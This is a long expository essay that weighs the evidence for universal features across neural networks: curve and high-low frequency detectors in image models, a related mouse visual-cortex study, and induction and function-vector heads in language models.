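A radial tuning plot shows how strongly each neuron responds to curves at different angles, with stronger responses plotted farther from the centre. A selective detector produces a narrow petal, and a full family of detectors looks like a flower. If no neuron responds at some angle, there is a gap between the petals.

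This is a good way to rank curve detectors, because one can compare how long and narrow their petals are, but it cannot reveal other kinds of units. A fur detector and a neuron that never responds to anything would both leave hardly a mark on the plot. A neuron that responded equally to arcs and cat faces would produce the same petal as a pure curve detector if the test images included no cats.

The researchers widened the test by drawing angles and gradually rounding them off. The curve detectors responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder, which is evidence against the idea that they respond equally to any bent line. But someone has to think of each new shape before drawing it, so however many shapes the researchers add, they learn nothing about what activates a neuron that responds to none of them.

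### Matching units in four networks

The best-known evidence that curve detectors recur is a figure in *Zoom In* that shows matching units in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues also report seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the scene collection Places365, and in plain networks they trained from scratch. They say they found curve detectors in every "non-trivial" vision model they had examined carefully.

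They do not say how many networks they examined or how many curve detectors each one has, and they do not give a rule for deciding that two units match. They also did not run the seven tests on the units in the other three networks. As stronger evidence, they wanted researchers to show that the same features form in many models and that the same weights connect them. The team planned three articles on curves, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. The published series includes only the first two.

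Even if all four matches are correct, many image networks could still lack curve detectors. If only 47% of image networks contained them, the chance of finding them in all four networks of an independent random sample would be $0.47^4$, or about 5%. These four are not a random sample, though. They are all well-known convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the image, so their agreement cannot show whether networks with a different design contain curve detectors.

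Curve detectors were also a familiar target by the time anyone compared networks. Olah and colleagues call them the kind of feature one might guess "a priori", and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that researchers had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. In InceptionV1, though, they emerged from a broad inspection of neurons, during which Chris Olah noticed that several formed a family. Olah and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of looking for a familiar feature, and left open whether such shared low-level features are "the exception or the rule".

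Combing, the short lines perpendicular to the curve, may be better evidence of universality than the curves themselves. Nobody would have included it in a description of a curve detector beforehand, yet the researchers saw it in curve detectors from many models. That makes it harder to attribute to a search for something expected. However, they did not measure how often it occurs. It also appears in line detectors, so it may come from the way networks build shapes out of edges rather than from anything specific to curves.

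A more systematic test of a related feature covers one of the four networks. In 2018, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, examined all 22,096 distinct units of AlexNet. They used 51 simple shapes, most of them at several rotations, which made 362 images. Earlier experimenters had shown the same images to monkeys while recording from V4, an area of the visual cortex beyond V1. For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues fitted a model that predicts its response from how sharply a shape's boundary curves (*κ*) and where on the shape the curve lies (*α*):

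$$g(\kappa,\alpha) = \exp\left(-\frac{(\kappa-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(\alpha-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right).$$

One unit responded best to a sharp point at the upper left. The model fitted many units about as well as it fitted good examples of V4 neurons.

The controls in this study are especially useful because they provide a baseline, which a figure of hand-picked matches lacks. Pospisil and colleagues repeated the test on a network with random weights, and 14% of its units still had a correlation above 0.5 with the model's predictions. Some resemblance to a curvature detector therefore comes from the network's design, without any training. But none of the untrained units fitted as well as the best trained ones.

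The study still cannot settle whether AlexNet has the same curve detectors as InceptionV1, because a unit tuned to a sharp point on one side of a shape differs from one tuned to gentle arcs. The researchers tested every unit, but for only one kind of property. 13% of the units did not respond to any of the shapes, and the researchers excluded units that responded to too few or too many shapes to be comparable with V4.

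### The missing curve detectors

In all the work on InceptionV1 described so far, researchers tried to explain single neurons. This approach can miss a feature in superposition, even one from a family they are looking for. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) showed that it had missed some curve detectors.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of the network, without giving them any description of a curve. In mixed3b, some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles where the neurons' radial tuning plot had gaps.

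The autoencoder also split a double curve neuron mainly into three features. Two each responded to curves at one angle, and the third responded to both angles. Gorton suspected that the third was an error in the autoencoder's output, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron carries two separate features. It also means that the split depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses, so the three features may not describe exactly what the neuron carries.

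Gorton extracted the features without supervision, but chose to examine curves because earlier researchers had already studied them in detail. Gorton found the new detectors with the same drawn curves and radial plots those researchers had used. The results include a few other features, such as a detector for gradual changes in brightness and one for boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton presents all of these as examples and does not try to show systematically that they are typical, so the study does not estimate what share of the features in mixed3b are curve detectors or what share can be interpreted. Because the study covers only InceptionV1, it can show that the curve family is larger than people thought, but not that the additional members are universal.

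Another experiment in the same paper suggests that curve detectors may be unusually easy to find. Several of InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, many features were spread across them. The features most concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters tended to be curve detectors. If curve features are less spread out than others, researchers who examine neurons one at a time will find them sooner, and may overestimate how neatly the rest of the layer is organized.

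### Ten features or one continuous feature

Filling the gaps raises the question of how many curve features there are. Any list of separate detectors divides a continuous range of angles into pieces, and the number of pieces may depend on the method.

Gorton later approached this by building rotation into the search. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to take the activations for one image and predict those for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. Each feature $f_i$ then includes a record of what happens when the image turns. To compare two features, Gorton tried every rotation and reflection *g* and kept the best match:

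$$S_{ij} = \max_g \cos(f_i,\, g f_j).$$

Two curve detectors at different angles get a high score, because turning one makes it resemble the other. When Gorton grouped the features of mixed3b by this score, the clusters largely matched the families that earlier researchers had sorted by hand. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave less distinct groups. This is decent evidence that the families are not just convenient labels. But the score is designed to group rotated copies, so it favours families like the curves. Gorton also again chose the layer because researchers already understood it well.

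Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) go further in *Structuring Sparsity*, arguing that the curve detectors are pieces of a single feature. Their method, a block-sparse featurizer, switches groups of directions on or off together, whereas a sparse autoencoder switches each direction separately. They tested it on curves because they knew in advance what a good method should find. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle.

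As a drawn curve rotates through 360°, the block's contribution to the activations traces a closed loop, $m(\theta)$. Apart from a constant, any smooth loop of this kind is a sum of waves,

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega=1}^{\infty}\big[u_\omega\cos(\omega\theta) + v_\omega\sin(\omega\theta)\big],$$

where $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are directions in the space of activations. The wave with *ω* = 1 repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The next two, which repeat every 180° and every 120°, account for 18% and 12%. Fel and colleagues checked that random noise did not explain these extra waves. In a control with the same amount of noise in place of the extra structure, each got only about 0.04%. They suggest that neurons whose responses repeat every half turn are picking up the second wave.

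On this account, the number of curve features in a sparse autoencoder is an artifact of the method. The argument is persuasive for the autoencoder, which can only represent a loop by covering it with separate directions, but less so for the ten neurons, which are parts of the network itself and have their own weights. A block of 16 dimensions also has room for several separate features, so fitting all the angles into one block does not prove that they form a single feature in the network.

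The distinction affects how researchers should compare networks. If two networks each have ten curve detectors spaced 36° apart, and the second set is shifted by 18° relative to the first, every detector is 18° away from its nearest counterpart. A strict rule for matching neurons might find no shared features, while a comparison of the whole loops would find that both networks represent curves in the same way. The two results would differ because of the choice of unit, even with identical measurements.

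Fel and colleagues tested the curve loop only in InceptionV1. In DINOv3, a much newer image model, they looked for other features and found ones related to lighting and shadows. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method better suited to comparing models, which learns one set of concepts for several image networks instead of matching separate lists afterwards. The method is meant to discover shared concepts in general, but a researcher could use it to test curves by passing the same drawn curves through all of those networks and checking whether the same shared concepts respond. That would be a much stronger test than the four-network figure, particularly if it included untrained networks as a baseline.

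## High-low frequency detectors, a feature researchers did not expect

High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side has only a coarse pattern. Researchers did not expect to find them, though they had expected Gabor filters and curve detectors before examining any image network. These neurons are a useful test of the claim that researchers find only what they already recognize. Their discovery also led researchers to suggest that animal brains might contain the same feature, and in 2026 neuroscientists reported something similar in mice.

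### What the neurons respond to

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Printed text and feathers have a high spatial frequency, and a blurred wall has a low one. A team found high-low frequency detectors while trying to describe the neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1. Chris Olah first noted them as worth studying. The team counted 15 among the 256 neurons of mixed3a, the layer just before the one with the best-known curve detectors. The detectors at first confused Olah and his colleagues, who later came to see them as simple and elegant.

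*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports three kinds of evidence for this reading. First, researchers synthesized several images to excite one neuron and pushed the images to differ, but all of them kept the contrast between fine and coarse patterns. Second, the photographs that most excite the same neuron include a microphone's mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers, both against blurred backgrounds. Some of these photographs contain no object boundary, such as one with watermark text. Third, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons in the family covered all 360 degrees.

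This is good evidence about what excites the neurons strongly. There is less evidence about their weaker responses, and no blind test like Cammarata's for the curve detectors.

### How earlier units build them

A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already respond to a contrast at a particular angle, or it could weight units with no preferred angle differently on each side of its receptive field. The weights in InceptionV1 mostly fit the second design. The strongest inputs fall into two clusters, one for fine textures and one for coarse, and every detector uses the same two clusters.

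The researchers checked this with a factorization, which approximates a large table of weights using a few simpler patterns. Let $w_{\theta,k}(p)$ be the weight from earlier unit *k* at position *p* to the detector for angle *θ*. Then

$$w_{\theta,k}(p) \approx h_k\,s_\theta(p) + l_k\,t_\theta(p), \qquad h_k,\,l_k \ge 0.$$

The numbers $h_k$ and $l_k$ give the unit's share in the fine and coarse clusters. The maps $s_\theta$ and $t_\theta$ show where each cluster excites the detector and where it inhibits it. In the fitted weights, one map is nearly the negative of the other. If $H(p)$ is the fine cluster's total activation at a position and $L(p)$ is the coarse cluster's, the detector therefore computes roughly

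$$\sum_p s_\theta(p)\,\big[H(p) - L(p)\big].$$

Suppose each half of a patch counts as a single position, with $s_\theta$ equal to +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Let $H - L$ be +1 for fine detail and −1 for a coarse pattern. A patch with fine detail on the left and a coarse pattern on the right scores 2, and its mirror image scores −2. A patch with fine detail on both sides scores 0 because the halves cancel. Rotating $s_\theta$ gives a detector for another angle.

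When the researchers drew patterns of a single frequency, the two clusters' responses depended mainly on the frequency rather than the angle, as they should if this account is correct. However, the fine cluster also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, and one of its units already seems to detect texture contrasts. InceptionV1 also compresses its signals between these layers, which may make the clusters look tidier than they otherwise would.

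### Why they help find object boundaries

In a photograph with a sharp subject and a blurred background, the amount of detail drops at the subject's outline. This drop is a useful cue even where the two sides have similar brightness and colour. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. They combine this cue with others, including ordinary edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

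Boundary neurons usually respond regardless of which side has the finer detail. A neuron for vertical boundaries, for example, receives positive weights from detectors for fine detail on the left and from detectors for fine detail on the right. Other neurons use negative weights to detect that an object continues without a break.

### The same detectors in other networks

The team also found the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. An AlexNet trained on pictures of places had some possible examples. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the four-network figure for curve detectors.

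However, the researchers compared circuits as well as neurons. When they repeated the factorization on AlexNet and on versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, each network gave one fine component and one coarse component. They had set the number of components to two, so finding two is not evidence of universality. The split into fine and coarse is evidence, because the detectors could have been built from units that already preferred a particular angle, and in these networks they apparently weren't. Olah and colleagues had wanted this kind of evidence for universality, which the published work on curve detectors did not provide.

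The discovery in InceptionV1 counts against the strongest version of the streetlight objection, since nobody had listed this feature in advance. But when researchers looked at other networks, they already had a description to search for. In the example of the invented network with 1,000 features, one type had moved from the unknown group to the known group, and it did recur. Researchers noticed it because its members form a family, and after some work they could describe it in a short phrase, so it was not a random draw from the unknown group. Neurons that remained confusing did not get their own articles, so this case provides little evidence about how often they recur.

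### The prediction about brains

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues wrote that artificial networks might predict a feature that biologists did not yet know about but could then find. They said such a discovery would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

A match of this kind would be hard to dismiss. Image networks might share a feature because they often learn from the same photographs, in which blurred backgrounds are common, or because many have similar designs. But a mouse does not learn to see from photographs, and its brain does not adjust its connections the way a network does in training. The match also could not be a result of researchers taking the description from neuroscience, as it could with Gabor filters.

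### Synthesizing images for mouse neurons

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (February 2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues described neurons that fit the prediction in some respects. They had started by asking, more generally, how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding to it.

Earlier experimenters had mostly answered this with gratings. A grating has an angle, a stripe width and a phase, so it can reveal only how a neuron responds to those three properties. A computer that adjusts an image pixel by pixel can produce shapes that nobody thought to draw. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) gives two reasons for the new study: the assumptions built into stimuli like gratings, and the earlier finding that images synthesized for mouse neurons often differ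 from Gabor patches.

The experiment runs in a closed loop, starting and ending with live mice. On the first day, the researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1 with a microscope. Overnight, they trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They tested the predictions on 100 photographs held back from training. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the highest value possible given the noise in the neurons' responses.

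The researchers then used the model to find the image that should excite each neuron most. Starting from noisy copies of this image, they synthesized a set of 20 by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right) - \lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i, I_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted response to the best image, and *d* is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the best. The second rewards a larger distance between the two most similar images, and *λ* sets how much this variety matters. The neuron can respond strongly despite whatever varies across the finished set, and its response probably depends on what stays the same. On the second day, the mice saw these images while the researchers recorded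 the same neurons.

This method requires much weaker assumptions than using gratings does, but it still requires some. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, an April 2025 preprint of the study by Ding, Tran and colleagues, takes the 85% threshold from the textbook complex cell, which responds at least that strongly to a suitable Gabor patch at any phase. A more serious worry is that the predictive model, itself an artificial network, might add patterns of its own. To test this, the researchers put simulated simple and complex cells through the whole procedure and got back Gabor patches, with a fixed phase for the simple cells and a shifting one for the complex cells. They also obtained similar images for a sample of 97 neurons when they changed the model's design, its random starting point and the method of synthesis.

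### Two parts of one receptive field

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene that affects its response. For some mouse neurons, the 20 images were almost identical, as they would be for a simple cell. A few neurons tolerated a change of phase, like complex cells, and others responded to almost any crop of a particular texture. But Ding and colleagues found that many neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part had to contain the same pattern in every image, while the other could contain different crops of one texture. They called this bipartite invariance.

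To test the description, they built new images from it. Each combined the fixed part of the neuron's best image with a random crop of a texture they had optimized for the other part. The mice also saw several comparison sets:

| Images shown to the mice | Average response |
|---|---|
| 20 varied images | 75% of the response to the best image |
| Best image, changed in random directions | 55% of the response to the varied images |
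| Patches of photographs similar to the best image | 63% of the response to the varied images |
| Texture crops across the whole receptive field | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| Fixed pattern in one part, texture crops in the other | 86% of the response to the varied images |

The 75% is below the 85% the model predicted, so the real neurons were a little less tolerant than their simulated copies. The altered images and the photograph patches were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than any of the varied images, yet they excited the neurons less. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change rather than any small change. In the last two rows, the two-part description works much better than a single texture.

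The texture contributed more to the response than the fixed pattern did. When the researchers removed the texture from the best image, the response fell to 33%, compared with 74% when they removed the fixed pattern. Their masks left some of the removed part visible, so both drops probably understate that part's importance. They also ruled out eye movements and the known influence of a neuron's wider surroundings as explanations, and found a similar structure when they used electrodes instead of the microscope.

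These figures cover only neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well. In 13 of the mice, about 79% of the candidates passed this filter, but in the first mouse only about 20% did. The filter would exclude many neurons like those in the Allen Institute's largest class, which did not respond reliably to anything on the screen. In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers then chose neurons for the second day from among those with unusually varied images. In the other five, they chose at random from all the neurons that had passed, and the main results also held in those mice.

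### Fine texture in the tolerant part

The link with high-low frequency detectors comes from an analysis of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons in six mice. In about 77% of them, the texture-tolerant part preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part, while only about 5% showed the opposite preference. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences, so the procedure does not seem to create the bias by itself.

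The researchers fitted the two-part description to every neuron in the sample, however well it suited that neuron, so the 77% is not the share of neurons with a two-part receptive field. They wrote that "many" neurons are of this type but gave no percentage. The median mouse neuron scored 0.65 on their index of partial tolerance, between 0.53 for simulated simple cells and 0.87 for simulated complex cells, which gives no obvious cutoff.

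The researchers next used the model to test whether frequency alone could drive the neurons. They kept one part of the best image and filled the other with patches from bird photographs. For 79% of neurons, the predicted response tended to rise as the fixed part became coarser, and for 65% it tended to rise as the tolerant part became finer. Both effects were weak, with median correlations of −0.14 and 0.09, so frequency explains 2% or less of the variation for a typical neuron.

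To study boundaries, the researchers filled the outlines of birds with one grating and the backgrounds with another. They used four equally large sets of images: one with a single grating throughout, and three in which the two gratings differed in frequency, in angle or in both. In the model, the image that produced the strongest response contained a boundary for 99.1% of neurons, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single grating. The gratings in the strongest image differed in frequency for 77.5% of neurons and in angle for about 60%. Random selection among the three kinds of boundary would give about 67% for each. The preference for boundaries is therefore very strong, while the preference for differences in frequency is more modest. All these results come from the model, and the researchers did not repeat the tests in live animals.

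### How close the match is

The mouse neurons clearly resemble the artificial detectors. Both respond to finer detail on one side of their receptive field and coarser detail on the other, and both seem useful for finding where one object ends. "Zoom In" had already named the feature in 2020, so the match cannot be dismissed as the result of neuroscientists searching a long catalogue of artificial features until one fit.

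The mouse neurons also differ from InceptionV1's detectors. An InceptionV1 detector responds to coarse patterns in general, whereas the fixed part of a mouse neuron responds to a specific pattern. When the researchers replaced that pattern with random patches of photographs, the response dropped to 55% of its usual level, though some of the drop may have been because the patches were too fine. The finer side is a better match because the exact texture matters less. With a texture optimized for another neuron, the response was still 74% of its usual level. The two sides of an InceptionV1 detector have nearly equal and opposite weights, while the mouse neurons depended much more on the texture than on the fixed part.

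It is also unclear whether the mouse neurons have a similar circuit. The study included wiring data for 19 neurons and 570 others they connect to. Receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation than those sending the signal. But the data do not show whether a two-part neuron gets its input from separate fine and coarse groups, as the artificial detectors do.

The resemblance therefore rests on two written descriptions. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Ding and colleagues wrote that similar patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, and that this suggests "universal visual representations". They omitted this claim from the abstract of the published paper. In its discussion section, they say only that the mouse result "closely parallels" the artificial detectors and that the feature may be common to both kinds of system. The published study includes no tests on artificial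 units. Researchers could compare the two directly by synthesizing 20 varied images for each of the 15 neurons in InceptionV1, and by showing mice the drawings that the InceptionV1 team used. For now, the match is promising but partial, and it falls well short of the extremely strong evidence that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

There would be another reason for caution if the neuroscientists had known what they hoped to find. In its acknowledgements, "Zoom In" thanks Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the 2026 paper, for deep engagement with its possible connections to neuroscience, so at least one member of the team had probably heard of the detectors. But the 2025 preprint credits Sanborn with funding and editing, not with conceiving the study. Sanborn also did not co-author the first version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), whose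 abstract already describes the two-part receptive field and boundaries defined by frequency. Neither that abstract nor the one from 2022 mentions artificial units. Abstracts leave out a lot, but the team seems to have found the pattern in mice first and made the comparison with artificial units later.

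## Induction heads in language models

Induction heads are parts of a language model that help it continue a sequence it has already seen. If "Ada Byron" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Byron". Researchers have found these heads in dozens of models, which probably makes them the best-known candidate for a universal circuit outside image networks. They found most of the heads with a quick test on random text. The test can cover every head in a model, but it checks for only one behaviour, so a low score gives almost no information about what a head does.

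### How an attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, alongside layers of ordinary neurons.

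For the token at position *i*, a head computes a query, $q_i$. For that token and each earlier one, at position *j*, it computes a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

$$a_{i\to j} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query. The weights for each position add up to 1, and a head "attends to" the tokens with the largest weights. It averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector at position *i*. Where a head attends therefore depends on its queries and keys, while what it copies depends on its values.

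### The two-step circuit

The induction rule is that after A B … A, the head attends to the earlier B and predicts that B comes next. The rule does not rely on memorized token pairs, so it works for any pair, including those that never occurred in training.

A single head has trouble following this rule. At the second "Ada" it has to find "Byron", but the vector for "Byron" starts out with no information about the word before it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

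1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information forward. The vector at "Byron" now also records that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Ada" that matches any key recording "Ada" as the previous token. It attends to "Byron" and raises the logit of "Byron", the score from which the model calculates that token's probability.

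Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described this circuit in 2021 after analysing small models that had attention heads but no ordinary neurons. They had noticed that several behaviours tended to occur in the same heads, and used the name "induction heads" for this cluster. As with the high-low frequency detectors, researchers discovered induction heads first and only later began searching for them.

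### Scoring heads on random tokens

The weights of larger models are much harder to read, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Using random tokens ensures that a head isn't just completing a familiar phrase.

Their first measure, the prefix-matching score, is the average attention weight that a head gives to the token that the induction rule picks out. Suppose the sequence is "lamp seven of blue lamp seven of blue", and an invented head has these weights during the repeat:

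| Current token | Token that followed it last time | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | seven | 0.8 |
| seven | of | 0.7 |
| of | blue | 0.6 |
| blue | lamp | 0.3 |

The score is the average, 0.6. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score 0.16 here, but only about 0.01 on a sequence of 50 tokens repeated once, so longer sequences make a better test. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. A previous-token head would score zero, and so would a duplicate-token head, which attends from the second "lamp" to the first "lamp" instead of to "seven".

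The copying score measures whether a head makes the model more likely to predict the token it attends to. In a simplified version, the score is $2s - 1$, where *s* is the attended token's share of all the logit increases the head causes. The score runs from −1 to 1. If the head attends to "seven" and raises that token's logit by 3 and other logits by a total of 1, *s* is 0.75 and the score is 0.5. An induction head has to score high on both measures.

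Neither score has a natural cutoff. Later researchers often label the top 2% of heads in each model "induction heads", which is convenient but guarantees that every model has some.

### What the scores cannot detect

Random tokens mean nothing in combination, so a test that uses them is a poor way to find heads that match by meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for such heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They reasoned that a head that copies a whole word should make the word's later pieces more likely as well as its first. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", such a head should make "ax" more likely before the model has reached the "w". The heads with the strongest effect tended to attend to the end of the earlier word instead of its first token, and they overlapped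 little with the heads that copied random tokens.

The two groups also did different jobs. Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms without the whole-word heads, but could still copy nonsense. Switching off the token-copying heads instead left it able to translate but not to copy nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token-copying heads and gave the model a sentence to copy, it paraphrased it. This is convincing evidence for two separate routes in three of the models, though the results for the fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

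Heads can also match by sound. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text. At "gleam", the last word in a line of verse, one head attended to the line break after "dream" and promoted another line break. Other heads matched words across languages, or related words such as "aunt" and "uncle". An induction score that counts only literal repeats does not measure this behaviour, even on real text.

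Other heads may follow the induction rule only for certain tokens, and so fail a test that uses random tokens. Heads can also score low because of the test's format. Olsson and colleagues noted that some heads that matched prefixes in real text would score anomalously low on test sequences without a start-of-text marker.

A high score also does not show what else a head does. Luger and colleagues found that one head in Haiku 3.5, already known for its role in measuring the width of a line of text, did three unrelated things. It attended from a line break to the previous line break, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model splits into two tokens. A head that carried out induction in a tenth of real cases and something unrelated in the rest could still get a perfect score on a repeated random sequence, because the sequence would trigger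 only the induction.

Olsson and colleagues found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores did more than copy text literally. In their largest model, one helped translate between English, French and German. Another picked out earlier lines with the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. Olsson and colleagues called these examples anecdotal and showed only three heads from a model with 1,600.

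### Evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use what came earlier in a text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

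*L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same short window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which cannot contain the two-step circuit.

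To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues modified the design so that each key was a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets *α*, and the function *σ* turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The mixture supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to copy. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

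In small models, the researchers also carried out ablations, which means removing a head's output and measuring what gets worse. Almost all the in-context learning in small models without ordinary neurons seemed to come from induction heads. But they had no ablations for their full-scale models, where they relied mainly on the timing, with only about 15 snapshots of each training run. Their own grading of the evidence falls accordingly:

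| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with ordinary neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Even "medium" seems slightly too high a rating for the bottom right cell. As Olsson and colleagues point out, a model may learn around this time to combine heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once, and we could not tell from the timing which of them mattered.

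### What recurs across models

Olsson and colleagues call both the attention pattern of induction heads and the circuits behind it universal. The pattern does recur reliably. It formed in all their models with more than one layer, including small models that they retrained only on books. Two outside researchers also contributed replications. Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads appear reliably in two-layer models without ordinary neurons.

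Scherlis and other Redwood researchers also tested how much of an induction head's effect on the loss the rule explains. Replacing the head's attention with a simple version of the rule preserved about 65% of the effect, and adding matches on two previous tokens preserved another 10%. Neither version accounted for the remaining quarter, even in tiny models.

Theoretical work gives a reason to expect induction heads to recur. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task that requires in-context learning. They proved that training can move the model's parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. With so few directions available, training runs with different random seeds should reach similar solutions.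 A full language model trained on real text can change in far more directions, so the result explains why the circuit is easy to learn but does not show that every model must use it.

The evidence that the circuit is universal is weaker than the evidence that the behaviour is. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and retrieves that occurrence's position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. The prefix-matching score cannot distinguish this from the circuit with a previous-token head, because both produce the same attention weights. A model that used this second mechanism would be evidence for weak universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, but against strong universality.

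The study also can't show how much random seeds matter, because the researchers trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A model counts as having induction heads even if only a few of its heads pass the test, so finding induction heads in every model doesn't show whether the other heads recur across models.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

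Many researchers use "in-context learning" in a different sense, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, also called few-shot learning. For example, a model that sees "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" should answer "dry". Literal copying cannot produce this answer, because "dry" does not appear in the prompt.

In 2023, two teams found that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Researchers can extract the vector for "give the opposite", add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, and get opposites. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

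To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that a prompt no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, *y* the right answer and $\bar a$ the average output, the head's score is

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

A high score means that this one head restores much of the missing information about the task.

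Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was only 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score.

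This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell, as earlier studies had reported. But in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two types of head were about equally important.

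The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot tasks and the induction heads for their attention to random tokens, then tested both on few-shot tasks. Using separate tasks for choosing and testing does not remove this advantage. But the advantage does not explain why removing induction heads should be no worse than removing random ones.

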